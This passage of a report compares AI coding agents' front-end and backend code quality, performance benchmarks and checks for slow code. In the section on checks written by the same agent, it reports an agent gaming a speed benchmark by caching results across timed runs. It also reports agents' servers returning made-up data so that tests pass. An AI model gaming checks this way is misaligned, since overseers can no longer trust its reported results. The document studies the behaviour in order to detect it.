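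Such habits usually add a constant overhead. The automatic checks in the C++ study looked at individual lines and could not detect a bad growth rate or a design that fails to use more machines. Among the problems they could detect, AI code drew about 20% fewer warnings than human code for redundant work and for poor choice or use of data structures.

Models may write the extra loops partly because they lack information about a company's existing functions. Annie Vella, an engineer at Westpac New Zealand, made this point about duplicated code in LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026). Vella added that people also rewrite utilities they don't know exist, but they can talk to each other.

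Tran and colleagues tested whether a coding agent writes more efficient code when told which inefficiencies to avoid. They removed the bodies of 50 functions known to contain inefficiencies and had the agent write them again. Each new version scored 1 if it was more efficient than the original, 0.5 if it was equal and 0 if it was worse. The average was 0.29 with a basic prompt and 0.39 when the prompt named the inefficiencies. With both prompts, the agent made functions less efficient more often than it improved them.

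In the production comparison, developers may have used AI for different kinds of functions than they wrote by hand, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. The comparison also counts everything from autocompletion to agents as "AI-generated". The data do not identify which models wrote the code, so some of the inefficiency may come from older models that nobody uses anymore.

None of these studies traces an outage to slow code written by an agent. In the C++ study, developers reverted AI-generated changes slightly less often than human ones. The harm from the AI-generated changes was gradual. They used more processor time and memory, and they made more work for reviewers, who left 1.92 times as many comments that had to be resolved before a merge. Longer reviews did not seem to remove more of the inefficient code.

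Agents' changes to open-source projects seem to need more repairs than humans' changes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed pull requests merged in the first half of 2025 for 30 days. They found later fixes for 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of humans'. Within the same repositories, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. These figures include fixes of every kind, not just performance fixes, and they leave out slow code that nobody noticed.

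In August 2026, Peng, Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max fix real bugs in Python projects (*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, 2026). They compared the speed of the fixes that passed the tests with that of the developers' own fixes. Overall, the models' fixes took between 97.5% and 101.7% as long to run as the developers', so the developers had no general advantage. Claude Opus 5 fixed the most bugs but ranked third for speed.

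For about 42% of the bugs with at least two different correct fixes, the fixes still differed in the number of processor instructions they used by more than chance would explain. In one case, the slowest approach used more than twice as many instructions as the fastest. The two slower approaches brought back a heavy dependency that the developer had deliberately removed, yet they passed every test.

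These results are encouraging for the models, but they are weak evidence about backends. The researchers timed the projects' ordinary tests, which mostly use small inputs and include setup time, so differences between fixes look smaller than they are. To keep the timings stable, they also left out every test that read files or used a network, which excludes most code that uses a database.

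## Front-end, backend and systems programming compared

In a 2026 letter, *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng writes that agents speed up front-end development most, followed by backend, infrastructure and research. He says agents are proficient in popular front-end languages and frameworks, and can check the pages they build in a browser and fix problems. Backend work takes more steering because corner cases can hide subtle bugs and security flaws. A backend bug may also corrupt a database so that it returns wrong results only occasionally. Ng rarely trusts models with critical decisions in infrastructure work, such as scaling a shop to 10,000 active users with 99.99% reliability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

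This is one experienced observer's judgment. The letter contains no measurements, and Ng calls the four categories an extreme simplification.

Ng's ranking is also about how much time people save, not code quality. Suppose writing code is 80% of a front-end job and an agent makes that part ten times faster. The job then takes 28% as long as before (0.2 + 0.8/10). If writing code is 30% of an infrastructure job, and the rest is testing and investigation, the same speedup means the job takes 73% as long (0.7 + 0.3/10). The ranking could therefore hold even if agents wrote equally good code in every field.

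### A front-end developer's objection

The web developer Adam Argyle takes nearly the opposite view in *Why AI Sucks At Front End* (nerdy.dev, April 2026). He finds that models write impressive Rust, TypeScript and Python but do badly at custom animations, layout, accessibility and components with many states. One reason is that a server team can choose the exact version of the language its code runs on, while a web page has to work with browsers, window sizes and input devices its author doesn't control.

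Ng and Argyle disagree less than the title suggests. Both think agents are good at routine pages and weak at visual design. Ng's example is a page of product descriptions, while Argyle's complaints are mostly about unusual interactions. How standard the work is may matter as much as whether the code runs in a browser or on a server. Argyle wrote before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 were released, so some of the complaints may be out of date.

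### Tests of both halves of the same application

*FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared front-end and backend work on the same websites. Six agent programs, all using the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, built sites from 101 written instructions. AI judges operated the pages in a browser (647 tests) and sent requests directly to the servers (604 tests). The researchers scored the results twice, and the stricter score also required the database logs to show that the site had read or stored the data.

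| Agent program | Front end | Backend | Front end, with database check | Backend, with database check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 67.8% | 83.4% | 64.7% | 77.8% |
| WebGen-Agent | 61.4% | 67.2% | 56.0% | 39.6% |
| OpenHands | 45.1% | 64.9% | 40.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-Code | 39.9% | 59.3% | 36.2% | 25.8% |
| TDDev | 23.3% | 41.2% | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| Bolt.diy | 22.8% | 35.9% | 20.3% | 12.7% |

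All six programs did better on the backend than on the front end when the database check was left out. When it was included, five did better on the front end, because their servers often returned made-up data instead of using a database. The exception was FullStack-Dev, the researchers' own program.

Nobody matched the difficulty of the two sets of tests, so a higher score in one column doesn't mean that the work is easier. But with the same model and instructions, WebGen-Agent was 16 points better on the front end and FullStack-Dev was 13 points better on the backend. The agent program therefore outweighed any built-in difference between the two kinds of work, at least for this model, which is far behind those of late 2026.

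A commercial test found a similar pattern. In *Agentic LLM Benchmark*, Şipi had 13 models build ten full-stack applications and tested both the server and the page. GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro produced working backend logic but weaker front ends.

Studies of public repositories conflict on how often maintainers accept user-interface changes from AI agents. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that maintainers of Android apps accepted 88% of these changes, one of the highest rates of any category, but found no significant difference between categories on iOS. Opu and colleagues, who looked at performance fixes, found that maintainers rejected user-interface changes especially often. Acceptance depends heavily on who is allowed to merge, so neither result is strong evidence about code quality.

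### Training examples and the Next.js evaluations

Ng's explanation that agents know popular front-end tools better is plausible, and Vercel, which develops Next.js, a framework for building websites with React, has tested part of it. For *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, Vercel wrote tasks that need functions introduced in Next.js 16 and missing from the models' training data. Vercel did not name the model it used.

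Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tasks. Its code usually compiled, but the agent often invented functions or used outdated ones. Vercel then put an 8 kB index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file that is always in the agent's context, and the agent passed every task. When Vercel instead offered the documentation as an optional tool, the pass rate stayed at 53%, because in more than half the cases the agent never opened it. An explicit instruction to use the tool raised the rate to 79%.

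A larger comparison, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, ran 21 tasks on named models on March 17, 2026. These are six of the twelve:

| Model | Tasks passed | With the documentation file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% |

The last column appears to add the tasks an agent passed with the file to those it had passed without it. If so, part of the gain comes from a second try.

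These results show that missing knowledge causes failures even in a very popular framework, and that documentation can fix many of them with little effort. Popularity can even be a disadvantage for new features, because models have seen many examples of the old ways. In *Web Standards and AI-driven development*, a talk from the web standards body W3C, Hazaël-Massieux (2026) quotes the complaint that a feature missing from the training data "doesn't exist".

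A lack of examples is also less of an obstacle for the strongest agents. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested agents on languages that almost nobody uses. One was Brainfuck, which has only eight commands and was designed to be hard to program in. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of 80 problems in it. The agents had a description of the language and an interpreter to test their code, and they could write programs that generated the Brainfuck. Much weaker agents solved far fewer problems with the same help.

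On the server side, *Constraint decay* found that agents did about twice as well in Flask as in Django, although both are widely used. The advantage that scripting languages had in EffiBench-X also did not appear in PerfCodeBench. Popularity is therefore at best a partial explanation for differences in correctness. It is a poor explanation for failures to scale, because N+1 loops and missing indexes are among the most widely discussed faults in backend programming, and models have probably seen thousands of warnings against each.

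### Why the Next.js scores cannot be set against backend scores

The Next.js and BackendForge tasks differ far too much in size for their scores (86% on Next.js and GPT-5.5's 28.6% on BackendForge) to measure the gap between front end and backend. Each Next.js evaluation is a small, self-contained project with one written task and some hidden tests, according to SourcePulse's *next-evals-oss*. A BackendForge service has about 42 operations and has to pass every test, so an agent whose services pass nearly all of them can still score low, though it could score far higher on the small Next.js tasks.

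Next.js is also partly a backend framework. Much of its code runs on a server, including several of the functions in Vercel's tests. One of these makes a page wait for a user's request, and another stores results so the server can reuse them.

Newer models pass nearly every task in this kind of test. On Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which cover a similar framework, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon passed every task as of early December 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 97%. These scores show that current agents can reliably add standard features to a modern web framework, but they don't measure how agents would do on harder front-end work.

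### Feedback from a browser or a server

An agent that can open a browser can see the page and, with the tools Next.js describes for version 16.3, can also read error messages, follow network requests and check which components the page redraws.

To measure how much such feedback helps, Lu and colleagues removed tools from FullStack-Dev. Removing the browser tool lowered the front-end score from 64.7% to 51.9% and hardly changed the backend score. Removing the backend tool lowered the backend score from 77.8% to 57.9% and raised the number of steps the backend agent needed from 75 to 115 on average. The backend tool only starts the server, sends one request, and returns the reply and any error messages.

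So feedback can help with backend work as well as front-end work, since an agent can test a server as easily as a page if someone gives it the means. But a quick check reveals less about a server. A missing icon is visible as soon as the page opens, whereas a server with a badly placed lock still returns a fast, correct reply to a single request. The agent needs a load test to see that fault, and tools for load testing and tracing did help in the microservice experiments.

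### Delayed faults and the cost of error

Infrastructure work provides some evidence that agents do worse on problems that don't show up immediately. *InfraBench* (2026) gave agents 12 tasks, such as recovering a failed database or a set of disks. Agents passed 91.5% of the functional checks, 80.9% of the checks on whether a repair lasts, and only 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up afterwards, for example by removing leftover packages.

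These percentages come from different tasks, so they don't show that the same repairs worked at first and then failed. The cleanup figure is based on only two tasks. Agents passed 188 of 432 checks on one and 1 of 54 on the other. Still, a team that ran only the functional checks would have missed all of these failures.

Front-end code also depends on hidden conditions. A page may fail in a browser nobody tried, or respond slowly on a cheap phone. The main difference is that reloading or replacing a page often removes the fault, whereas a server bug can leave wrong data that remains after someone fixes the code.

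This makes backend errors more harmful, so people check backend code more carefully and agents save less time on it. That supports Ng's ranking of how much agents speed up each kind of work, but it doesn't imply that agents make more errors in backend code. The ranking has exceptions, since a broken payment button can lose a shop more money than a slow internal report.

### Facts that the agent does not have

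Ng's remaining explanation is that infrastructure involves complex tradeoffs. Many of these depend on facts outside the code, such as how many users the company expects or how long an outage it can tolerate. Agents building Red Planet Labs' social network addressed fairness only after the task description specified how unevenly followers were distributed.

Agents do much better on large systems projects when someone else has worked out what to change. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks taken from design proposals for projects such as the Python interpreter, the Java platform and Kubernetes, which manages programs across a cluster of machines. The projects averaged 2.4 million lines of code, and human developers had changed about 5,500 lines to carry out each proposal.

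The two best agents, both using Claude Opus 5, each completed 14% of the tasks. The most common problem was that an agent changed only some of the modules it needed to change. Three agents were then given a list of the files and interfaces in the human solution. With this list, the completion rate rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Opus 5 and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent could in principle have worked out much of this information from the code, so the result does not isolate the effect of missing facts. It does suggest that deciding what to change is a large part of the difficulty. Writing the code was also hard, since Claude Opus 5 failed two thirds of the tasks even with the extra guidance.

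*sudo L7* (November 2026) tests engineering judgment more directly. Its 60 tasks resemble the work of a senior ("staff") engineer, and an attempt fails if it misses any essential point. In one task, the agent must make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra 31%. The leaderboard gives only one figure per model, so it can't show whether models judge backend questions worse than front-end ones.

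Front-end work also requires such decisions. When part of a page depends on slow data, Next.js lets the programmer show a placeholder until the data arrives, reuse an earlier copy, or make the whole page wait. The right choice depends on the product. A shop can probably show a product's rating from an hour ago, but a bank shouldn't show an old balance. Missing facts therefore make agents worse at both kinds of work, but probably matter more for backends, where the design depends on future load as well as on what users need to see.

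### Slow front-end code

Several people who work on web performance say that agents write slow code for browsers as well as servers. If they are right, slow code is a weaker reason to treat backend work differently. Osmani (2026), in *Web Performance Engineering in the Age of AI*, argues that AI tools optimize web code for correctness but not for performance. An article on DZone, a site for software developers, lists typical faults, such as unnecessary libraries and heavy calculations that the page repeats whenever it redraws. Argyle complains of getting the "heaviest, jankiest solution" unless the prompt asks for a particular performance technique.

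Next.js describes one such fault, using the example of a blog with a visitor counter. A blog post is the same for every reader, so the server can prepare it in advance and send it immediately, but the counter needs a fresh number for each visit. If the programmer fetches that number in the wrong place, the whole page has to wait for it. The page is still correct and looks fine on a developer's fast machine, just as the N+1 loop does with three orders in the database.

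These are practitioners' accounts, and none measures how often agents make such mistakes or compares agents with human developers. Better evidence would be easy to collect, because free tools already measure how fast a page loads and responds. *WebCoderBench* (2026), for example, includes page performance among its 24 measures of generated web applications.

Slow code has different consequences in the browser and on the server. Browser code runs on each visitor's own device, so a million visitors don't compete for the same processor as they would on a shared server. It can still slow down as the amount of data grows, and a slow page can overload the backend. If a page lists 100 products and requests the details of each one separately, it has moved the N+1 loop into the browser, where every query also has to cross the internet.

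### Is there a gap, and is it narrowing?

Nobody has measured the gap between AI models' front-end and backend code well enough to put a number on it. The two tests that covered the front end and backend of the same applications don't show a consistent front-end advantage, and they used models that are now old. The evidence for a gap in scalability is better, but it comes mostly from the nature of the work. Shared data, simultaneous requests and extra machines create ways to fail that a web page doesn't have.

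Agents are improving quickly at systems work. On *TensorBench* (June 2026), a set of 199 tasks on a compiler for numerical code, Claude's score rose from 42.7% to 64.8% between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and the score of OpenAI's Codex rose from 38.7% to 58.8% between versions 5.4 and 5.5. Front-end scores rose just as fast from one version to the next. On the Next.js tasks without documentation, GPT-5.2 Codex passed 52% and GPT-5.3 Codex passed 86%.

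Future comparisons with such front-end tests will tend to show a narrowing gap even if the real difference isn't shrinking, because the front-end scores can't rise above 100%. Agents still have plenty of room to improve at operating a backend. On *DiagDBench* (November 2026), which has agents diagnose and repair faulty databases, the best agent used GPT-6 Astra and scored 56 out of 100. That score supports Ng's caution about infrastructure, but it can't be compared with the Nuxt results, just as BackendForge results can't be compared with those for Next.js.

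A fair comparison would give the same model and agent program front-end, backend and systems tasks that take skilled people about equally long. The agent would need equally good documentation and suitable tools for checking its work, such as a browser for front-end tasks and a load generator for backend tasks. Scoring would have to be equally strict, and speed tests equally realistic. For example, the tests might load a web page on a cheap phone over a slow network, and run a server with a full database and many simultaneous users.

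Existing work covers parts of this comparison. FrontierSWE v2 gives every model the same time limit in several fields, but Epoch AI lists no front-end category for it. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (August 2026) assigns each error in a multi-part application to the front end, the server or the stored data according to its cause, so an empty page doesn't count against the front end if the database failed to save anything. To test Ng's ranking, researchers would also have to time people doing the same tasks with and without agents, including the time spent reviewing the code and repairing it later.

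## Automated checks that catch or prevent slow code

A team can reduce slow code without having someone read every line. It can ask the agent for efficient code, set numeric limits, give the agent a profiler, have a model revise or review the result, or run automatic checks before and after each release. The evidence is much stronger for methods that show the agent measurements than for those that only add instructions or criticism.

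### Efficiency requests, repeated revision and reviewing models

Kadam made the broadest comparison, combining new experiments with a review of 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the papers and extracted their results, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. About three quarters of the published results report an improvement in the quality that the technique targeted. But few studies gave the model as many attempts without the technique as with it, and only 70 of the 628 measured any quality besides the target and correctness.

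Kadam tested ten techniques on small programming tasks, using four models and equal numbers of model calls. The fair baseline for a technique that uses four calls is best-of-four sampling, in which the model writes four solutions and a program picks one. This table gives scores on EvalPerf, which ranks each program against reference solutions by the number of processor instructions it uses. Higher scores are better, and differences smaller than about 2 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, could be due to chance.

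| Technique | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 78.1 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 73.4 |
| Prompt that asks for quality | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Model criticizes and revises its own code | 75.3 | 76.7 | 75.5 | 78.9 |
| Separate reviewer | 78.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.6 |
| Best of four | 77.0 | 77.6 | 80.8 | 77.0 |

No technique helped on all four models. The quality prompt, which named the qualities the code should have, produced no reliable gain on any model and a clear loss on two. With only one call per task, it lowered the score on all four, by 0.2 to 5.7 points. Revision and review helped the smaller Gemma model and hurt gpt-oss-120b. The reviewer was the same model in a separate context with a list of criteria, so the experiment doesn't show what a stronger reviewer would achieve.

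Many techniques look better when researchers measure time instead of instructions. Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, 22 of them designed to improve efficiency. All 22 beat a single attempt on EffiBench, which measures clock time, but only nine did so on EvalPerf, which counts instructions. Clock time is much noisier, varying by 12% between runs in one set of measurements that Kadam cites, while instruction counts varied by 0.03%. Of all 66 techniques, only one beat best-of-n sampling on its main target by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about two such wins.

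Some techniques also made the code worse in other ways. Self-revision lowered Claude Opus 5.5's share of correct answers on HumanEval+, an older set of small problems, from 96.4% to 89.5%. That loss may be specific to a benchmark the models had probably seen in training, because no technique made a reliable difference on contest problems published after their training. But self-revision also lowered Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in real repositories, from 75.2% to 68.5%. Using a separate reviewer did not lower that rate (76.6%). With one call per task, the quality prompt added 4 to 7 maintainability warnings per thousand lines for every model.

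None of the ten techniques showed the model how long its code took to run. Even the best-of-four program chose between solutions by their style and security warnings, not their speed. So Kadam's main experiment is good evidence against relying on a general request for efficient code, but it provides little evidence about agents that can measure how fast their code runs.

### Profilers and benchmarks for the agent

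In *PerfBench*, an early test of having agents measure performance, Garg, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sundaresan (2025) gave agents 81 real performance bugs from projects for .NET, Microsoft's software platform. They compared the standard OpenHands agent with a version that had to write a benchmark, change the code and rerun the benchmark. This version also received a short table of results instead of the benchmark's full output, which often exceeded 10,000 tokens.

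| Model | Standard agent | Agent that benchmarks its fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 81 (1.2%) | 12 of 81 (14.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 81 (3.7%) | 16 of 81 (19.7%) |

The scoring probably exaggerates the improvement. A fix counted as a success if it passed the project's tests and improved at least one of the agent's own benchmarks without worsening any other. The standard prompt asked only for a script that reproduced the error, so an agent that fixed the bug without writing a benchmark would apparently have been marked as failing. A fix could also count as a success by speeding up something other than the reported problem. Both models are now far behind the best current models.

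*PerfAgent*, from July 2026, is a better test because it uses the tests and expert solutions from GSO and SWE-fficiency. After each of up to five attempts, a control program rebuilds the software, tests it and runs a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. The profiler checks which function is running 100 times a second, including functions written in C that Python's standard profiler can't detect. A language model briefly summarizes the results for the agent, and the control program keeps the fastest correct version.

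The table shows how often GPT-5.1, given different kinds of feedback, matched the human expert. The SWE-fficiency tasks are a random sample of 100. The expert-matching figures exclude patches that exploited the test.

| Feedback after each attempt | GSO, matched expert | GSO, correct | SWE-fficiency, matched expert | SWE-fficiency, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard OpenHands agent) | 19.6% | 88.2% | 26% | 82% |
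| Running time | 29.4% | 91.2% | 46% | 80% |
| Running time and test results | 20.6% | 96.1% | 46% | 93% |
| Running time and profile | 34.4% | 95.1% | 57% | 83% |
| All three | 39.2% | 96.1% | 74% | 90% |

The profile helped with speed, and the test results helped mainly with correctness. The overall gain is not due to chance, though the smaller differences may be. On GSO, the full system matched the expert on 27 tasks where the standard agent did not, and the reverse happened on only seven.

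PerfAgent reached 39.2% on GSO at $2.88 per task. Running the standard agent five times and picking the best patch with the help of the hidden tests gave 26.5% at $11.01 per task, so extra attempts don't explain the gain either. Just telling the agent how to use the profiler gave 16.7%, no better than the standard agent, so a team should run the profiler automatically instead of leaving it to the agent.

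In one NumPy task, the profile helped the agent speed up a text-replacement function. The agent's first two attempts added shortcuts around the existing code, making the function 1.4 and then 2.4 times faster. The profile showed that the function still spent much of its time creating a separate object for every element, which the shortcuts could not avoid. The agent then wrote a dedicated routine in C, which raised the speedup to 5.6 times.

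The level of detail in the measurements also matters. In an older experiment that Kadam describes, CodeLlama-70B's programs became 51.9% slower after the model was given only their total time and memory use, but 9.6% faster after it was given a line-by-line profile.

It is unclear how much a profiler helps the newest models. Without PerfAgent, GPT-5.5 solved 40% of GSO's tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44%, about what GPT-5.1 achieved with it. The newer models may already profile code on their own. But in the microservice experiments, a tool for load testing and tracing helped Qwen3.7-Max, a 2026 model. Performance bugs also remain hard for a standard agent. *CppPerf* (2026) reports that OpenHands reproduced the substance of the developers' fix for only 47 of 347 C++ bugs (13.5%), although this count excludes any different fix that works equally well.

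### Numeric limits and a query-count test

An instruction like "make it fast" becomes testable when it includes a numeric limit. *PERFOPT-Bench* rejects any patch that doesn't reach a preset speedup. None of these experiments isolates the effect of stating a limit in the prompt. For example, Red Planet Labs' seek-count rule worked well, but the company changed other instructions during the same months.

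For the order page, the most useful limit is on the number of database queries. This test loads 10 orders, then 1,000, and fails if the query count rises by more than three. The helper functions are placeholders for those in the team's framework.

```python
def queries_for(n):
    reset_database()
    create_orders(n)    # each order has a different customer
    with count_queries() as counter:
        reply = client.get(f"/orders?limit={n}")
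    assert len(reply.json()) == n
    return counter.total

def test_order_page():
    assert queries_for(1000) <= queries_for(10) + 3
```

The batched version runs two queries both times and passes. The N+1 loop runs 11 queries for 10 orders and 1,001 for 1,000, so it fails. The allowance of three is there because some libraries split a long list of customer IDs into several batches, which adds a query or two for a thousand orders.

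A time limit is much harder to set than a limit on the number of queries, because the query count is the same on every machine and the running time isn't. Suppose the test database runs on the same machine as the application and answers each query in 0.1 ms, while the production database takes 1 ms. The loop then takes about 100 ms in the test and a second in production. With a limit of 500 ms, the loop would pass the test. A limit of 50 ms would catch it, but the batched version might also exceed that on a busy test machine.

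Timing noise is a serious problem on the shared cloud machines where many teams run their tests. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2019 study in which the standard deviation of repeated benchmark runs in the cloud ranged from 0.03% to over 100% of the average. The researchers in that study could detect a 10% slowdown only by running the old and new code on the same machine in random order.

Teams therefore tend to choose generous limits. Even the stricter one-second limit that a maintainer suggested for Devin's test in Cal.com would have let the new code become 14 times slower.

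The query-count test has to load enough data to expose an N+1 loop. In an example from Scout Monitoring's *The Performance Bugs AI Writes That Pass Code Review* (2026), one went undetected because the tests used only three posts. Scout sells monitoring software, and its article gives examples but no data on how common they are.

The test also can't detect defects that leave the number of queries unchanged:

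- **A missing index.** A query that scans a million rows counts as one, the same as a query that reads a single row through an index.
- **Lock contention.** The test has only one client, which never waits for another.
- **An overloaded partition.** A query to the busiest partition in a cluster counts the same as a query to an idle one.

It also ignores slow loops inside the application and calls to other services, unless the team counts those calls too.

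### Query plans, load tests and production monitoring

Other checks can detect these defects, but each needs realistic data or traffic:

| Check | N+1 loop | Missing index | Lock contention | Overloaded partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-count test | Yes | No | No | No |
| Query-plan check | No | Yes, with realistic table sizes | No | No |
| Load test before release | Usually | Yes, with a full-size database | If clients compete for the same data | If the load is as uneven as in production |
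| Production monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Production monitoring seems to be the most effective check, but it detects a defect only after the code is live and under enough load to cause trouble.

A query-plan check gets the database's plan for running each important query and fails if the plan includes a full scan of a large table. In Scout's example, a login looks up a user by e-mail address. The only index on that column ignores case, but the model's query searches for the exact text, so the database scans eight million rows and every login takes 400 ms longer.

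The check needs the production indexes and realistic table sizes. It can also catch badly ordered indexes by limiting how many rows the database reads for each row it returns. For the e-mail lookup, that number should be close to one, but the scan raises it to eight million. The check can't detect an N+1 loop, because each query in the loop has a good plan.

A load test that runs automatically before each release can find contention as well as slow queries. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* describes a usable procedure. The researchers warmed up each system for 90 seconds, measured it three times under a mix of requests and averaged the results. They removed the pauses between simulated users' requests, which can hide a slow server. They compared latency instead of throughput, because throughput barely changed when the servers had spare capacity and depended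 heavily on the hardware when they did not.

A load test can still miss contention for a lock if the simulated customers spread their purchases too evenly. Suppose each purchase locks the product's row for 5 ms, which limits sales of any one product to 200 a second. A test with 1,000 purchases a second spread over 500 products sends each row only two a second, so the shop passes. If 300 customers a second try to buy the same product in a sale, the queue for its row grows by 100 every second. A test can also miss an overloaded partition for the same reason, if every simulated user has about the same number of followers.

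Load tests are also slow. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study in which the performance test suites of ten Java and Go projects took between 11 minutes and almost nine hours to run. A team might therefore check query counts and query plans on every change, and run a full load test each night or before a release.

Production monitoring records latency, errors and queries per request while real customers use the system. It can catch problems that depend on conditions the tests don't include. In another of Scout's examples, an assistant tidies a method by removing a cache. The method runs 40 times per request, and without the cache each run calls an external pricing service, so the slowest requests take three times as long.

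A team can limit the damage from slow code by first sending a small share of traffic to the new version and comparing it with the old one. This works well for an N+1 loop, which slows the new version's requests from the start, but less well for contention. If both versions use the same database, a lock that the new code holds too long delays requests from both, so the comparison shows little difference. Some contention may also not appear until the new version handles all the traffic.

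### Checks written by the same agent

An agent can write most of these checks, but if it misunderstands the workload, it is likely to build the same mistake into the test. Suppose it assumes that the order page shows only one customer's orders. It writes a loop that looks up the customer for each order, then a query-count test in which every order belongs to the same customer. Some ORMs keep each loaded row in memory for the rest of the request, so the loop fetches that customer only once. It runs two queries whether there are 10 orders or 1,000, and the test passes. On the page that staff use to see everyone's orders, the same loop runs 101 queries for 100 orders from 100 different customers.

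The test's code is correct, so rerunning it or adding more orders won't help. A reviewing model given the same task description may repeat the assumption. Starting the review in a fresh session, as in Red Planet Labs' phased validation, can reduce a model's bias toward an earlier design, but it doesn't add information about who the customers are.

Agents can also exploit a flaw in how a benchmark measures speed. An early version of the PerfAgent experiment gave the agent only the average time over repeated runs. The agent appeared to match the expert on 62 of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, but it cheated on 18 of those, mostly by storing a result in the first run and reusing it later. Timing only the first run reduced that number to three. Luu's regex agent likewise appeared to beat the standard library until Luu tried a holdout benchmark.

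Performance tests can be poor even when no language model wrote them. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2023 study of benchmarks that a program generated from unit tests. Their two recurring defects were unstable timings and workloads that were too small. Taking table sizes and the distribution of orders per customer from production avoids workloads that are too small and keeps the agent's guesses out of the test data.

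A team can also check the test itself by putting a known fault into the code. If someone replaces the batched query with an N+1 loop and the query-count test still passes, the test data must be wrong. This check would reveal in a few seconds the problem of having only one test customer, but it would not reveal a badly placed lock, because the test never runs two clients at once.

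## What human engineers still have to decide and check

People oversee an agent's work by stating the expected load and acceptance criteria, choosing the design, reviewing the code, and judging the measurements. A query-count test can catch an N+1 loop without anyone reading the code, but only if someone knows that staff will use the order page to see many customers' orders at once.

No study shows how many hours of human oversight or how many reviewers a backend needs. There seems to be no experiment in which agents build the same backend under different amounts of oversight. The available evidence comes from surveys, counts of review activity, the accounts of experienced engineers, and experiments that changed what an agent was told. The evidence on performance is weakest for code review.

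### Stating the load and the acceptance criteria

An agent may need to be told how many customers a company expects next year, even if it has read the company's entire codebase. Red Planet Labs' agents likewise needed to be told how widely follower counts vary.

Engineers can work out an acceptance criterion with simple arithmetic. Suppose a shop expects 200,000 orders on its busiest day, 15% of them in the busiest hour. That makes 30,000 orders in an hour, or about 8 a second. If short bursts reach three times that rate, the service has to accept 25 a second. At an average of 50,000 orders a day, the database gains about 36 million orders in two years. The criterion could then be that, with 36 million stored orders and 25 new ones a second, 99% of orders go through within 300 ms and the service never loses or duplicates an order.

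It is harder to know which other facts matter, such as whether most orders during a sale are ever for a single product. Someone from the business has to know that such sales happen, and an engineer has to know why they matter for the database.

Vague instructions can also add work. Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments for AI models, has seen imprecise wording lead an agent to build a system for matching players before the core of the game existed (quoted in Luu, 2026, *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*).

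### Choosing the design: ten projects built with Cursor

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how people directed an agent through whole applications. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, which was set to select the language model automatically, so the results can't be attributed to any one model.

In a pilot study, the researchers gave Cursor eight descriptions of applications and responded to whatever code it produced. They got only basic features. As the projects grew, they stopped running or developed serious logical errors. The researchers then devised a procedure called the Feature-Driven Human-In-The-Loop framework:

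1. A person describes the application and settles on the technology, sometimes after asking Cursor for suggestions.
2. Cursor writes a list of requirements and a plan that divides the application into separately testable features. The person corrects both.
3. Cursor sets up an empty project with a working database connection and a test page.
4. For each feature, Cursor writes the database and server code first. The person sends requests to the server, and Cursor starts on the pages once the replies are right. The person then tries out the feature and reports faults, often with error messages or screenshots.
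5. The person tests the whole application against the requirements and asks for repairs.

One researcher directed all ten projects and wrote none of the code. The finished applications, which included an online shop, a social network and a point-of-sale system, averaged 16,965 lines. Two researchers ran each one and checked every requirement by hand. Each application met between 85% and 96% of its requirements, with an average of 91%. Of the 16 unmet requirements, 11 were missing from the applications and five were implemented with logical errors.

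This suggests that people add a lot by correcting the requirements, dividing up the work and testing each part. But the pilot was not a proper control, because by the main study the researchers had written new descriptions and gained practice with Cursor. They also introduced all the steps at once, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

Many design faults remained. Kashif and colleagues used two static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. CodeScene reported 1,305 issues, mainly duplicated code (383), methods with too many branches (377) and overlong methods (171). SonarQube reported 4,805 issues. The researchers discarded 1,612 of these as false alarms, and SonarQube rated 318 of the remaining 3,193 as critical or worse. The totals are hard to interpret because the researchers did not run the tools on comparable applications written by people.

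The framework had no step in which someone reviewed the structure of the code, and Kashif and colleagues suggest adding one. They also warn that static analysis is poorly suited to finding faults in a system's architecture.

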